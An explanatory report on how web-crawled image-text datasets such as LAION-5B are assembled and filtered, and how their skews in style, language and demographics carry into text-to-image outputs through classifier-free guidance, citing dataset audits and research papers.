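# Skewed content in web-crawled training data and its effect on what image models produce

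## How images from the web become training data

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written request, called the prompt. It learns to do this from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures, each paired with a short text. Nobody could write that many captions by hand, so most developers have taken both pictures and texts from public web pages, using software to collect them and make nearly all of the selections. In the resulting mix, which nobody planned, drawings, cartoons and anime (Japanese animation, and drawings in its style) are common, shops and picture-sharing sites supply a large part of the material, and some people and places appear far more often than others. A dataset has a skew when the share of something in it differs from that thing's share in a stated baseline.

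Much of what researchers know about such collections comes from one dataset, LAION-5B. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) described in *LAION-5B* how they assembled 5.85 billion links to images, each with its caption, and made the collection available for anyone to inspect. *The Algorithmic Gaze* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher, founded LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, in 2021. The early versions of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone can download, were trained on LAION-5B.

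### From a web page to a pair

*Models All The Way Down*, a visual essay on the dataset by Buschek and Thorp, reproduces a typical picture with its text, "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear". The picture comes from a shop, and pictures like it reach a training set as follows.

First, a web crawl has to find the page. Common Crawl, a US non-profit, has copied public web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. A recent one holds around 3 billion pages. The crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner can tell crawlers to stay away, so the snapshots leave out some sites, as well as the photographs that people keep only on their phones.

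LAION's software then searched the code of the stored pages for image links with alt text, a short description that stands in for a picture when a browser cannot show it. Screen readers read alt text aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index the page. LAION used it as the picture's caption and left out images that had none. According to Buschek and Thorp, this excluded most images, since under 40% of those on the web have alt text.

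Next, a language detector sorted each caption into English, another language, or no clear language, a class that included many names of products and places. LAION then downloaded the pictures themselves, using about 300 machines at a time. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the blog post that announced the dataset, lists the crude checks made at this stage. The software removed captions of fewer than 5 characters, image files smaller than 5 kilobytes, and files so large that they might crash the system. It also removed duplicates, but only when two entries had the same web address, so the same picture at two addresses counted as two pictures.

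### What CLIP learns, and what it filters out

At this point LAION had more than 50 billion candidates, many with captions that had little to do with their pictures. To remove these, LAION used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image and a text match.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. In training, CLIP receives a large batch of image-text pairs and compares every image with every text in the batch. Training then adjusts both networks so that the true pairs score high and the mismatched ones score low. When Schuhmann and colleagues trained their own versions on LAION data, they used batches of more than 30,000 pairs, so each picture had one right caption and tens of thousands of wrong ones. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which measures how nearly they point in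 the same direction:

similarity = (image · text) / (length of image × length of text)

A trained CLIP model can also classify images. A researcher scores a photograph against a series of sentences, such as "this is an image of a dog", and picks the sentence with the highest score. This requires no labelled pictures, which is why CLIP and its imitators became standard tools for recognising images as well as for cleaning datasets.

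LAION kept an English pair if it scored at least 0.28, and any other pair if it scored at least 0.26. This step removed about 90% of the candidates. Accounts differ on how LAION chose these thresholds. Beaumont wrote that people set them after inspecting test results, while Buschek and Thorp describe a trial model that LAION compared with standard benchmarks. Buschek and Thorp found that 16% of the pairs in LAION-5B lie within 0.01 of the cut-off, so raising the thresholds by 0.01 would have removed about 937 million of them.

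Buschek and Thorp found that the images with the highest CLIP scores were mostly ones containing writing that the alt text repeated. OpenAI had trained CLIP to recognize matches using 400 million image-text pairs that it never published. Schuhmann and colleagues conceded that by using CLIP as a filter they took on its flaws and biases, and that nobody outside OpenAI could easily assess these. Filtering with CLIP has nevertheless become routine. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the same procedure, a CLIP score and a cut-off, in a later data-filtering project called DataComp.

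### Subsets, tags and the aesthetic score

LAION published the surviving pairs in three parts by language: 2.32 billion in English (LAION-2B-en), 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion with no clear language. The files contain links and captions, so anyone who wants the pictures must download them from the original sites. Some links stop working over time, so two developers who download the dataset a year apart will get slightly different sets of pictures.

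Each entry also includes the estimated chances that the picture has a watermark and that it is sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. Beaumont reported 6.1% of the English part as watermarked and 2.9% as unsafe. LAION tried to filter out illegal material, but it tagged most of the offensive pictures and kept them in the dataset, leaving developers to decide whether to drop them.

The last step selected images by how much people would probably like them. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the model LAION built for this, which predicts how people would answer "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Its training examples were 176,000 ratings of AI-generated pictures, about 250,000 photographs from a photography contest site, and 15,000 logos. The model is only a weighted sum of the numbers that CLIP assigns to an image. LAION used it to score the English image-text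 pairs and published nested subsets at several minimum scores.

| Selection | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Candidates before the CLIP filter | more than 50 billion |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion |
| English captions (LAION-2B-en) | 2.32 billion |
| English, aesthetic score 5 or higher | 600 million |
| English, aesthetic score 6 or higher | 12 million |
| English, aesthetic score 6.5 or higher | 625,000 |

Schuhmann names the 600 million pairs that scored 5 or higher as the training data of Stable Diffusion 1, which is a slight simplification. The model first trained for 237,000 steps on all of LAION-2B-en and 194,000 steps on a high-resolution subset of LAION-5B. It then trained for 905,000 steps, about two thirds of the total, on pictures that had passed the aesthetic filter. For that stage its developers also required an original size of at least 512 by 512 pixels, according to Hugging Face's *Stable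 Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, a technical summary on the site where many developers publish models. Small or plain pictures therefore did reach the model, but early in training.

### What a diffusion model learns from the pairs

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means that it makes images by removing noise step by step. In training, the software takes a picture from the dataset and adds random noise to it, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that almost nothing remains visible. The model receives the noisy picture with its caption and has to predict the noise. Training then adjusts the model to shrink the error:

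error = ‖ε − ε̂(x, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise the software added, ε̂ is the model's prediction of that noise, x is the noisy picture, t is the amount of noise and c is the caption. (Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture to reduce computation.) The model can work largely from the picture while most of it is still visible, but when noise hides nearly all of it, the caption is the main clue left, and the best prediction depends on what pictures with such captions usually look like.

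To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and gives the model the user's prompt in place of a caption. The text half of CLIP turns the prompt into numbers that the model can use. The model predicts the noise, the software subtracts some of it, and these steps repeat until a picture emerges. CLIP thus selected the image-caption pairs for Stable Diffusion 1, supplied the numbers used to calculate their aesthetic scores, and encodes the prompts.

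### Why the web over-supplies some pictures

For a site to be prominent in LAION-5B, it needed a lot of pictures, alt text on most of them, and alt text that CLIP would match to the picture. These conditions multiply. Of two sites with equally many pictures, one with alt text on 80% of them and a 20% pass rate at the CLIP filter would supply eight times as many pairs as one with 20% and 10%. (The figures are invented, but the real differences between sites are large.)

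Shops do well on all counts. Shopkeepers write alt text to help search engines find their products. Buschek and Thorp counted 140 million pairs from Shopify, which hosts online shops, or 2.4% of LAION-5B. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) traced about 6% of the entries in the English part to Shopify's image server. By contrast, no single site supplied even 0.05% of C4, a well-known collection of web text that the paper examined in the same way. Pinterest, where users collect and share pictures, supplied nearly 155 million of LAION-5B's pairs, about one in forty. Pinterest makes its visible captions out of alt text, so its users learned to write some. SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations, supplied 72 million. It seems to fill in the alt text automatically with the words on each slide, and CLIP scores images highest when they contain writing that matches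 the alt text.

Stock agencies, which license photographs and illustrations, also depend on search, because a picture won't sell if nobody can find it by typing what it shows. Willison (2022), in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, built a searchable database of the 12 million pictures with an aesthetic score of 6 or higher. The most came from Pinterest (about 1,044,000), followed by the print seller Fine Art America (601,000) and the stock agency 123RF (497,000). Taylor and colleagues found a similar pattern in the larger subset with scores of 4.5 or higher, where 25 domains, mainly shops, stock agencies and web hosts, supplied about 36% of 1.2 billion pictures.

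DeviantArt, where artists post their work, and Redbubble, where they sell it on shirts and stickers, are both among the 25 largest sources of the pictures that score 6.5 or higher. Both sites carry a lot of fan art, which means fans' drawings of characters from films, games and anime. A popular character can appear many times in the training data for two reasons. Thousands of people draw the character, and a check for duplicates should not remove these drawings, because each is different. The official poster or publicity still is also copied unchanged across news sites, shops and blogs. LAION's check for duplicates missed these copies because it compared only addresses, and each copy has its own.

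In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) compressed the CLIP numbers for each picture so that they could search the whole English part of LAION for near-identical images. They found roughly 700 million duplicates, about a third of the set, and estimated that 91% of the matches were correct. One picture occurred more than 5,000 times. Elazar and colleagues looked at the captions and found that about half were exact repeats of another caption. Repeated captions don't always mean repeated images, since a shop may give one caption to ten different photographs. Training on such a set uses the repeated picture far more often than the rest, and the developers of Stable Diffusion 1 did nothing further to remove duplicates.

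### Skewed compared with what?

Whether all this makes a dataset skewed depends on the baseline, and studies use at least three: the world, the web as a whole, and what a user expects. The same number can count as skewed under one baseline but not under another. Caption language is a good example because all the figures needed for the comparison are available.

English captions make up 40% of LAION-5B, or 51% if one leaves out the pairs with no clear language. Buschek and Thorp calculated that this comes to 1.6 captions for every English speaker, which implies about 1.45 billion speakers, or some 18% of the world's population. The share of captions in English is therefore more than twice the share of people who speak it. It is close to the share of websites in English, since about 45% of the sites in Common Crawl are mainly in that language, though this comparison is rough because it counts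 sites rather than images. The language detector also made mistakes. It labelled 34 million captions as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers, and many of them are in English. But these captions are only 0.6% of the dataset, too few to change either comparison.

The third baseline depends on who the user is. Stable Diffusion 1 learned mainly from English captions, which is not a problem for someone who writes prompts in English but is a serious defect for a Swahili speaker. The full dataset had only one Swahili caption for every 35 Swahili speakers, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5* page warns that the model will not work as well in languages other than English.

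The world is hardly usable as a baseline for drawings. Unlike the fraction of the world's people who live in India, the fraction of cats that are cartoons has no natural value. A claim that a dataset holds "too many" drawings has to mean too many compared with the web, or with what people who type "a cat" hoped to see.

### What developers disclose

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained 1,008 links to confirmed or likely images of child sexual abuse. On 30 August 2024, LAION released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. It leaves out 2,236 links that, according to LAION (2024), matched lists from child-protection organisations and from Thiel.

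Few other developers have let outsiders examine their training data. In 2022 Schuhmann and colleagues listed large private collections, including OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs for CLIP and Google's 6.6 billion for BASIC, a similar model. Since then, even developers who used to be open have disclosed less. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had named the LAION subsets that it used to train its early models. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, it disclosed only "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Taylor and colleagues, who quote this description, suggest that scrutiny of LAION and of AI developers may be the reason.

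Schuhmann and colleagues argued that LAION-5B gives a fair idea of what most companies' closed datasets contain, because those companies crawl the web in the same way. That may well have been true in 2022, but nobody without access to the closed datasets can check it. The comparison also leaves out synthetic data, which LAION-5B did not set out to include. Studies that count training images therefore mostly cover LAION's datasets and the older open models trained on them. For most newer systems, outsiders can examine only the images they generate.

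## Why the mix of training images should affect outputs

To infer anything about a system's training data from its pictures alone, outsiders need a theory of how the data shape the pictures. The standard theory is that a text-to-image model approximates the distribution of training images given a caption, or p(image | caption). This distribution is like a list of every possible image with a probability beside each, and the probabilities change with the caption. For "a red apple", nearly all the probability falls on images of red apples. The caption doesn't mention style, so how the model divides that probability between photographs, watercolours and clip art depends only on how its training images are divided between them.

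A diffusion model is trained to minimise the average squared error of its predictions. When noise hides most of a picture, the prediction with the smallest error is an average of all the clean pictures that could lie underneath, weighted by how often each kind appeared with such a caption. A model that exaggerated the common kinds or evened out the mix would make larger errors. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) explains that the predicted noise, with its sign reversed, points towards more probable pictures. Software that follows these directions from many random starting points should therefore produce each kind of picture about as often as it occurred in training.

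### The share that counts

It follows that the share of anime in the whole dataset is the wrong number to look at. Suppose (the figures are invented) that anime makes up 15% of all training images but 60% of those with the caption "girl with a sword". The model should then answer that prompt with anime 60% of the time. The two percentages are connected as follows:

odds of anime under the caption = odds of anime overall × (rate of the caption on anime images / rate of the caption on other images)

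In a dataset where 15% of images are anime, the odds that an image is anime are 15 to 85, or about 0.18. If a caption is 8.5 times as common on anime images as on others, the odds for images with that caption rise to 1.5, meaning 60% of them are anime. The same dataset might contain hardly any anime images with the caption "quarterly sales meeting".

Most prompts never appeared as captions in the training data, so the model relies on similar captions, and its text encoder (in Stable Diffusion 1, the text half of CLIP) determines which captions count as similar. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) describes the encoder as the first place where a skew can enter. If the encoder associates "doctor" mainly with men, the encoded prompt is skewed before the model starts generating the image.

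Captions add to the skew because people leave out what they take for granted. Hardly anyone posting a photograph of a cat writes "photo", and a fan posting on an anime site has little reason to write "anime". Suppose a dataset has 700 photographs and 300 drawings of cats, and 5% of the photographs have the word "photo" in their captions. If half of the drawings have a word such as "cartoon" in theirs, the plain "cat" captions cover 665 photographs and 150 drawings, so drawings make up 18% of the images the model learns to associate with "cat". If only a tenth of the drawings are labelled, they make up 29%. Captions also mention things that the picture doesn't show and omit things that it does. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found many such mismatches in web datasets, which weaken the link between a word and its pictures.

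Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, cite a finding by Preethi Seshadri and colleagues that much of the apparent exaggeration of gender stereotypes in Stable Diffusion comes from comparing short, neutral prompts with more detailed training captions. A researcher who counts the wrong training images can therefore overestimate amplification, which is the extent to which a skew is larger in the outputs than in the training data.

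### Guidance

Image generators rarely sample from p(image | caption) as it stands. Doing so tends to give incoherent pictures that don't match the prompt, for reasons that remain unclear, according to Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*. Almost all modern text-to-image diffusion models therefore use classifier-free guidance, a method by Ho and Salimans that strengthens the prompt's influence. During training, the software drops the caption from a random fraction of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a caption and without. When making a picture, it obtains both predictions at every step and combines them:

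guided prediction = ε̂(x, t) + w · [ε̂(x, t, c) − ε̂(x, t)]

The bracket contains what the caption adds. The number w is the guidance scale, which users can often set. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, at w = 1 the model uses the ordinary captioned prediction, and above 1 it exaggerates the caption's effect. (Ho and Salimans's values are 1 lower, so their 1 is a 2 here.) The usual settings are well above 1. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives defaults of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2, a newer model from Black Forest Labs.

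Since the predictions stand for directions of rising probability, adding them corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Ideally, the finished pictures x would follow this distribution, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one:

p(x) × [p(x | c) / p(x)]^w

For "girl with a sword" at w = 2, anime has a weight of 0.15 × (0.60 / 0.15)² = 2.4 and everything else has a weight of 0.85 × (0.40 / 0.85)² ≈ 0.19. Anime's share is 2.4 / 2.59, or about 93%. Each further unit of w multiplies the odds of anime by 8.5, which is equivalent to counting the prompt's evidence one more time.

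The table gives the share of anime for this caption and two others, again with invented figures.

| Caption | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "girl with a sword" | 15% | 60% | 93% | 99% |
| "girl reading" | 15% | 30% | 51% | 72% |
| "girl at a bus stop" | 15% | 10% | 7% | 4% |

Guidance can favour a minority style, although people often describe it as favouring the majority. In the middle row, only 30% of the pictures of a girl reading are anime, but that is twice anime's share of the whole dataset. Guidance therefore raises the proportion of anime in the outputs, to just over half at w = 2.

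### What the calculation assumes

The arithmetic treats each style as a block, as if every anime picture fitted the caption equally well and every other picture fitted it equally badly. A slightly weaker condition is enough, namely that variation within each style contributes the same factor. Kim and colleagues give the exact relation. With r = p(x | c) / p(x), the amount by which the caption raises a picture's probability, it becomes:

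odds of anime at w = odds of anime at 0 × (average of r^w over anime pictures / average of r^w over other pictures)

The jump to 93% depends on this assumption as much as on guidance. Suppose instead that 8.5% of anime pictures and 1% of other pictures show a girl with a sword, that all of these are equally likely to have the caption, and that no other pictures have it. Anime still makes up 60% at w = 1. But r is now the same for every picture of a girl with a sword and zero for the rest, so raising it to a power favours neither style. The formula therefore predicts 60% at every higher w as well.

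Which version is more accurate probably depends on the stage of generation. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) point out in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* that only broad, average features of a picture survive in the noisy early steps. If the style appears before the sword, a half-formed picture fits the caption mainly because of its style, which is roughly what the block calculation assumes. Guidance also acts on those early steps.

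An experiment by Kim and colleagues fits this reading. They coloured a standard set of handwritten digits red or green, with the red share ranging from 20% for one digit to 80% for another, and trained a diffusion model to draw a requested digit. Without guidance, the colour shares in the output were within 2 percentage points of those in the training data. With guidance, they moved further from the training shares, and about two thirds of the shift happened between the two lowest settings. The formula applied to finished pictures predicts almost no change, because a finished 3 is equally recognisable in either colour. Guidance probably acted on the colour earlier, while the digit's shape was still unclear.

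The direction of the shift also matched the table. It depended on whether a digit was redder than the model's pictures in general, not simply on which colour was in the majority. Kim and colleagues saw the same thing with gender in pictures of occupations. The dividing line was 61% women in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2, so an occupation with 55% women at low guidance tended to shift towards men. When they altered the no-caption input to lean male, the dividing lines fell to 52% and 50%.

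### How far real samplers depart from the formula

Even with a perfect model, guidance does not produce the distribution in the formula. The formula strengthens the caption's effect on clean pictures, but the software strengthens it separately at each noise level, which gives a different result. Bradley and Nakkiran worked out a case in which each "picture" is a single number, with a variance of 2 across all pictures and 1 among those that match the caption. At w = 3 the formula gives a variance of 0.5, while two standard samplers give 0.25 and about 0.39, so both produce less variety than the formula predicts. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports departures from the formula at every guidance strength in a different family of models, which fill in hidden pieces of the data instead of removing noise.

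*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) shows a starker gap between the formula and the samples. For two classes that don't overlap at all, the formula predicts that guidance changes nothing. The paper proves that samples instead crowd towards the edge of the requested class farthest from the other class, and it calls these extremes "archetypes". If drawings and photographs behave like the two classes, guidance should make anime look more stereotypically like anime, in addition to any change in how often it appears.

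Jin and colleagues describe another way that rare kinds of picture become rarer in the output. When a prompt allows several kinds, guidance in the early steps pulls every half-formed picture towards their weighted average, which is closer to the common kind. Later steps don't move pictures from one kind to another, but by then few are close enough to the rare kind to end there. Jin and colleagues' proof assumes that neither kind is more common without a caption, so the kind that is common for the prompt is also more common than it would be without a caption. The proof is therefore consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that the no-caption share determines the direction of guidance's effect.

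This effect has limits. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) chose prompts for which the model FLUX-Klein-9B split almost evenly between two options, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated pictures from the same 512 random starts at each guidance setting. One option became more common as guidance rose, but the other still appeared even at high settings, and their mathematical model also implies that the collapse is bounded. By contrast, the block calculation for "girl with a sword" at w = 7.5 leaves about one picture in 1.6 million that isn't anime, a figure that shouldn't be taken literally.

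The settings used to generate pictures can also affect skew. Roos and colleagues changed only these settings and kept the trained models fixed. On small datasets with a known skew, low guidance and few denoising steps could reduce the skew below its level in the data, while higher settings pushed it above that level. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", between 94.9% and 98.7% of pictures matched the gender stereotype, depending on the number of steps.

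Smith and colleagues argue instead that the generator itself exaggerates skews because this reduces its training error. That is hard to reconcile with the mathematics, since a model minimises its error by reproducing the training shares. It is also hard to reconcile with the coloured-digit results, where the unguided model came within 2 points of those shares. A large model trained on messy captions may well match the shares less closely than a small one trained on digits. But theory gives a stronger reason to expect amplification from guidance, though it also predicts that guidance will shrink some skews.

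### Things learned together and things hardly learned

A style brings other features with it. If most training pictures of girls with swords are anime, they probably also share large eyes, flat colours and certain costumes. A model learns to produce these features together because they rarely appear separately in its training data and linking them reduces its error. Researchers call this entanglement. One dataset used by Roos and colleagues is an extreme case, since 95% of the faces labelled "young" belong to women and 95% of those labelled "old" to men. A model that learns this distribution correctly will produce a man about 95% of the time when asked for an old person, even though the request doesn't mention gender. It can learn that age and gender vary independently only from the remaining 5% of pictures, which show young men and old women.

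Entanglement can even override an explicit request. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which prompts such as "boy feeding woman" produced images of a woman feeding a boy.

A subject with only 100 pictures in the English part of LAION-5B supplies about one training example in 23 million, so failing to learn it barely raises a model's average error. Udandarao and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in several web datasets. They found that a few concepts were very common and a great many were rare, and that models handled the rare ones worse. Guidance is unlikely to fix this, because it multiplies the difference that a caption makes, and a caption the model has barely learned makes little difference.

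### The case for recombination

A model can learn "photograph" from millions of photographs and "sword" from drawings, museum pages and shops, and then combine the two, so it isn't just looking up old pictures. Bradley and Nakkiran illustrate their paper with pictures that Stable Diffusion XL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, made for the prompt "photograph of a cat eating sushi using chopsticks", although real photographs of that scene must be scarce.

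For two descriptions a and b, the ideal combination is:

p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x) × [p(x | a) / p(x)] × [p(x | b) / p(x)]

This formula is exact if, for any given picture, whether the caption mentions a is independent of whether it mentions b. It can be used even if no training caption mentions both, as long as the model has learned how each description changes the probabilities. If models work at all like this, the number of training photographs of girls with swords matters less than how well the model has learned photographs, girls and swords individually.

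How well real models handle unfamiliar captions is less certain. Pfrommer and colleagues mention research suggesting that diffusion models may do this through something like guidance, and warn that this may introduce biases. Udandarao and colleagues argue that when such models appear to handle new concepts, it is largely because those concepts were in their training data. Their argument concerns single concepts, however, so models may still be able to combine familiar concepts in new ways.

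Recombination is limited because a model can't easily separate features that almost always appeared together in its training pictures, and it can't use a part it never learned.

### What the theory predicts

If the theory is right, skew should be largest in attributes the prompt doesn't specify. The share of drawings among outputs for "a cat" should roughly match their share among training images with similar captions, after adjusting for guidance. The same model should produce a much higher share of drawings for "a warrior princess". If the share were the same for every prompt, the argument from captions would be wrong.

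The skew should also shrink when the user says explicitly what they want. Suppose that, among the sword pictures, captions of non-anime pictures include the word "photo" fifty times as often as captions of anime pictures. Adding "photo" to the prompt then cuts anime from 60% to about 3% at w = 1. Under the block assumption, guidance now helps the user, lowering the share to about 0.5% at w = 2. The effect should be weaker where captions seldom include the relevant word, or where the requested features rarely occur together.

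Finally, removing a style from the training data should remove a model's ability to draw it, however explicit the prompt. People who think models can recombine what they have learned might expect some of the ability to survive, since a model trained only on photographs has still learned outlines, flat colours and large eyes. Experiments that train models without drawings can measure how much survives. If such a model still drew convincing anime on request, recombination would be much more powerful than the theory suggests.

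## What audits have found in the datasets

Testing these predictions first requires knowing what the training images show. Nobody can look through billions of pictures, so auditors label a sample by hand, search the captions for particular words, or train a classifier on a labelled sample and run it on everything else. Classifiers cover the most pictures, but their mistakes don't cancel out as the number of pictures grows. A classifier that mistakes a tenth of all photographs for paintings will have the same error rate on a billion pictures as on a thousand.

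### Photographs and renditions

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) made a detailed count of styles in LAION-400M, a dataset LAION published in 2021, as part of their research on CLIP, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They wanted to train CLIP models on photographs alone and see how well they recognised drawings, so they had to find the drawings in the dataset and remove them. They first removed near-duplicates, which left 199.7 million pictures.

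One member of the team then sorted 19,000 pictures by hand into three classes, at a rate of 750 to 1,000 an hour. Pictures with fine-grained texture counted as natural, including high-quality computer renders as well as photographs. Pictures with flat or simplified texture, typically sketches, paintings and graphics, counted as renditions. The third class, "ambiguous", included collages, photographs with large drawn elements, images consisting mainly of text, and hard cases such as a tattoo on a clearly visible back. Two colleagues later relabelled 3,000 of the pictures, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them. The original label seems to have been one of the three votes, which makes a match more likely.

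The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of the hand-labelled pictures and applied two of them to the whole dataset, one to identify natural images and the other to identify renditions. They counted a picture as ambiguous if the two classifiers disagreed. They did the same for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled pictures that was the standard training set for image recognition before web-scale datasets.

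| Dataset | Setting | Natural | Ambiguous | Rendition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M without near-duplicates | default | 60.7% | 25.4% | 13.9% |
| LAION-400M without near-duplicates | strict | 28.4% | 63.7% | 7.9% |
| ImageNet | default | 89.2% | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet | strict | 36.0% | 63.6% | 0.4% |

At the strict setting, the classifiers label a picture only when their confidence is high, and 98% of those labels were correct on validation pictures. The 7.9% share of renditions, about 16 million pictures, is therefore close to a guaranteed minimum. At the default setting, renditions were almost twelve times as common in the web data as in ImageNet.

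The default figure of 13.9% is probably too low. Among the 19,000 hand-labelled pictures, which the team describes as random, 4,978 (26%) were renditions. The validation and test sets in that sample each have exactly 1,000 pictures of each class, so the team may have added pictures to the rarer classes. But 23% of the other 13,000 pictures were also renditions. The classifiers gave lower figures than hand labelling for other collections too. In a set of paintings called DomainNet-Painting, they classed 56% of the pictures as renditions, compared with 80% by hand.

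The strict setting, which caught about 41% of the renditions in the test set, provides another check. If it caught the same fraction in the full dataset, the true share is around 19%. A reasonable guess is therefore about 20%, with a range from roughly 14% to 25%.

Removing near-duplicates halved the dataset, but Stable Diffusion 1 trained with most of the duplicates still in place. The share of renditions among its training images could therefore be higher or lower than these figures.

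This scheme has no separate class for anime. Anime stills count as renditions, as do oil paintings and clip-art arrows, while a glossy computer-rendered character may count as natural. The share of renditions in the table is therefore only a rough upper limit on the share of flat-coloured anime in the dataset, and the three classes aren't enough to work out the actual figure.

The team also had no class for AI-generated pictures, and a dataset from 2021 can't contain many. LAION-5B is nearly as old, and its first version appeared before Stable Diffusion's public release in August 2022. Audits of these two datasets therefore can't show how common AI-generated pictures have become in newer crawls.

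### An estimate of one third

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) give a much larger figure in *Opt-In Art*. Stable Diffusion 1 was trained mainly on pictures with an aesthetic score of 5 or higher, and they estimate that 32.9% of these, more than 191 million, contain artwork. They wanted the number for comparison because they were training a similar model on photographs with almost no art in them. They give few details about how they made the estimate.

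The 19-percentage-point difference between 13.9% and 32.9% doesn't measure how much art the aesthetic filter added, mainly because the two teams counted different things. Ren and colleagues' list of art includes sculptures, stamps, logos, tapestries, installation art and advertisements. For example, one of them inspected 10,000 pictures by eye from SA-1B, a collection of camera photographs, and counted 315 as artistic. These included 120 sculptures and 71 stamps, but only 62 paintings, drawings, illustrations and pieces of digital art.

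A photograph of a statue counts as art under this definition. Mayilvahanan and colleagues would have called it ambiguous or natural, because the stone keeps its texture. The same is true of a photograph of a living room with a painting on the wall, which contains artwork but isn't a rendition. Conversely, a flat diagram of a water pump is a rendition, though few people would call it art.

The two figures also cover different sets of images. One describes LAION-400M with near-duplicates removed, and the other describes a subset of the later, larger English collection with duplicates included. The aesthetic filter may well favour paintings, but only a test of the filter can show by how much. The 32.9% figure does support the looser claim that art of some sort, including photographs of it, made up a large part of Stable Diffusion 1's training data.

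### Names in the captions

Searching captions takes less work than classifying pictures, and researchers can use it to study particular characters and people. Baio (2022), in *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images...*, searched the captions in a database that Willison had built from the pictures with an aesthetic score of 6 or higher. Baio listed about 600 fictional characters, 1,800 artists and nearly 2,000 famous people, and Willison's software counted the captions that contained each name.

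Superheroes from recent films did best among the characters.

| Character | Captions with the name |
|---|---|
| Captain Marvel | 4,993 |
| Black Panther | 4,395 |
| Captain America | 3,155 |
| Batman | 2,950 |
| Superman | 2,739 |
| Luke Skywalker | 2,240 |
| Darth Vader | 1,717 |
| Mickey Mouse | 520 |

Even a popular character like Captain Marvel appears in only about one in 2,400 captions in the sample, but the sample is 2% of the 600 million pictures with a score of 5 or higher. Stable Diffusion's training data could easily include 100,000 or more captions that name such a character.

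These are counts of words in captions. A caption containing "Batman" may belong to a film still, a comic page, a child's costume or a printed shirt, and a "black panther" may be an animal. Characters with everyday names, such as Link and Mario, produce many false matches. A fan's drawing captioned "finally finished this!" is missed because the caption doesn't name the character. The counts therefore suggest how much a model could learn about Batman, but they don't measure how many drawings of him were in its training data.

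Baio couldn't explain why several internet celebrities with huge audiences, including MrBeast and Charli D'Amelio, didn't appear in any captions, even though tens of thousands of the pictures seemed to date from the previous year. Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of cottages and gardens, was the most frequently named artist, with 9,268 captions. Only three of the top 25 artists were still alive. Greg Rutkowski, a living fantasy artist whose name users often put in their prompts, appeared in only 15 captions. His pictures may be more common elsewhere in the training data, and some may have captions that leave out his name.

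The sources of the 12 million pictures are only weak evidence of their style. About 47% came from 100 domains. Redbubble supplied 90,000 and DeviantArt 67,000, compared with 232,000 from SmugMug and 121,000 from Flickr, two sites for photographers. But Pinterest, the largest source, hosts pictures of all kinds, and a picture's address often doesn't show where it first appeared. ArtStation, a portfolio site for professional illustrators, supplied only 6,292 pictures, and another 2,740 from other sites had "artstation" in the caption.

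### Counting the people

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) audits the people in almost an entire dataset. The team used a copy they had downloaded in September 2022, which held 375.7 million pictures, or about 91% of the original. YOLO11, a standard object detector, drew a box around every person it found. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender labels from software and from humans no longer matched reliably at that size. This left about 200 million people in 107.5 million pictures, so roughly 29% of the pictures show somebody large enough to classify.

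Nobody had a classifier suited to such messy crops, so the team built its own. For gender, they showed 3 million boxes to three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and chose 100,000 on which the models agreed. For boxes with both men and women, agreement between two of the three models was sometimes enough. They used these examples to train a smaller, faster model that chooses between male, female, mixed and unclear. It was right on 97% of held-out examples, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the held-out examples were also ones on which the larger models had agreed. It scored 95% and 90% on two outside collections with human labels.

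The team sorted people into seven ethnic groups: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. This required an extra step. For each group, they searched the alt text for country names and related words, took a million boxes from the matching pictures, and kept a box only if all three models chose the group that the caption suggested. They kept 33.5% of the boxes for Black people and 2.7% for Latino people. The resulting classifier was right on 87% of held-out examples.

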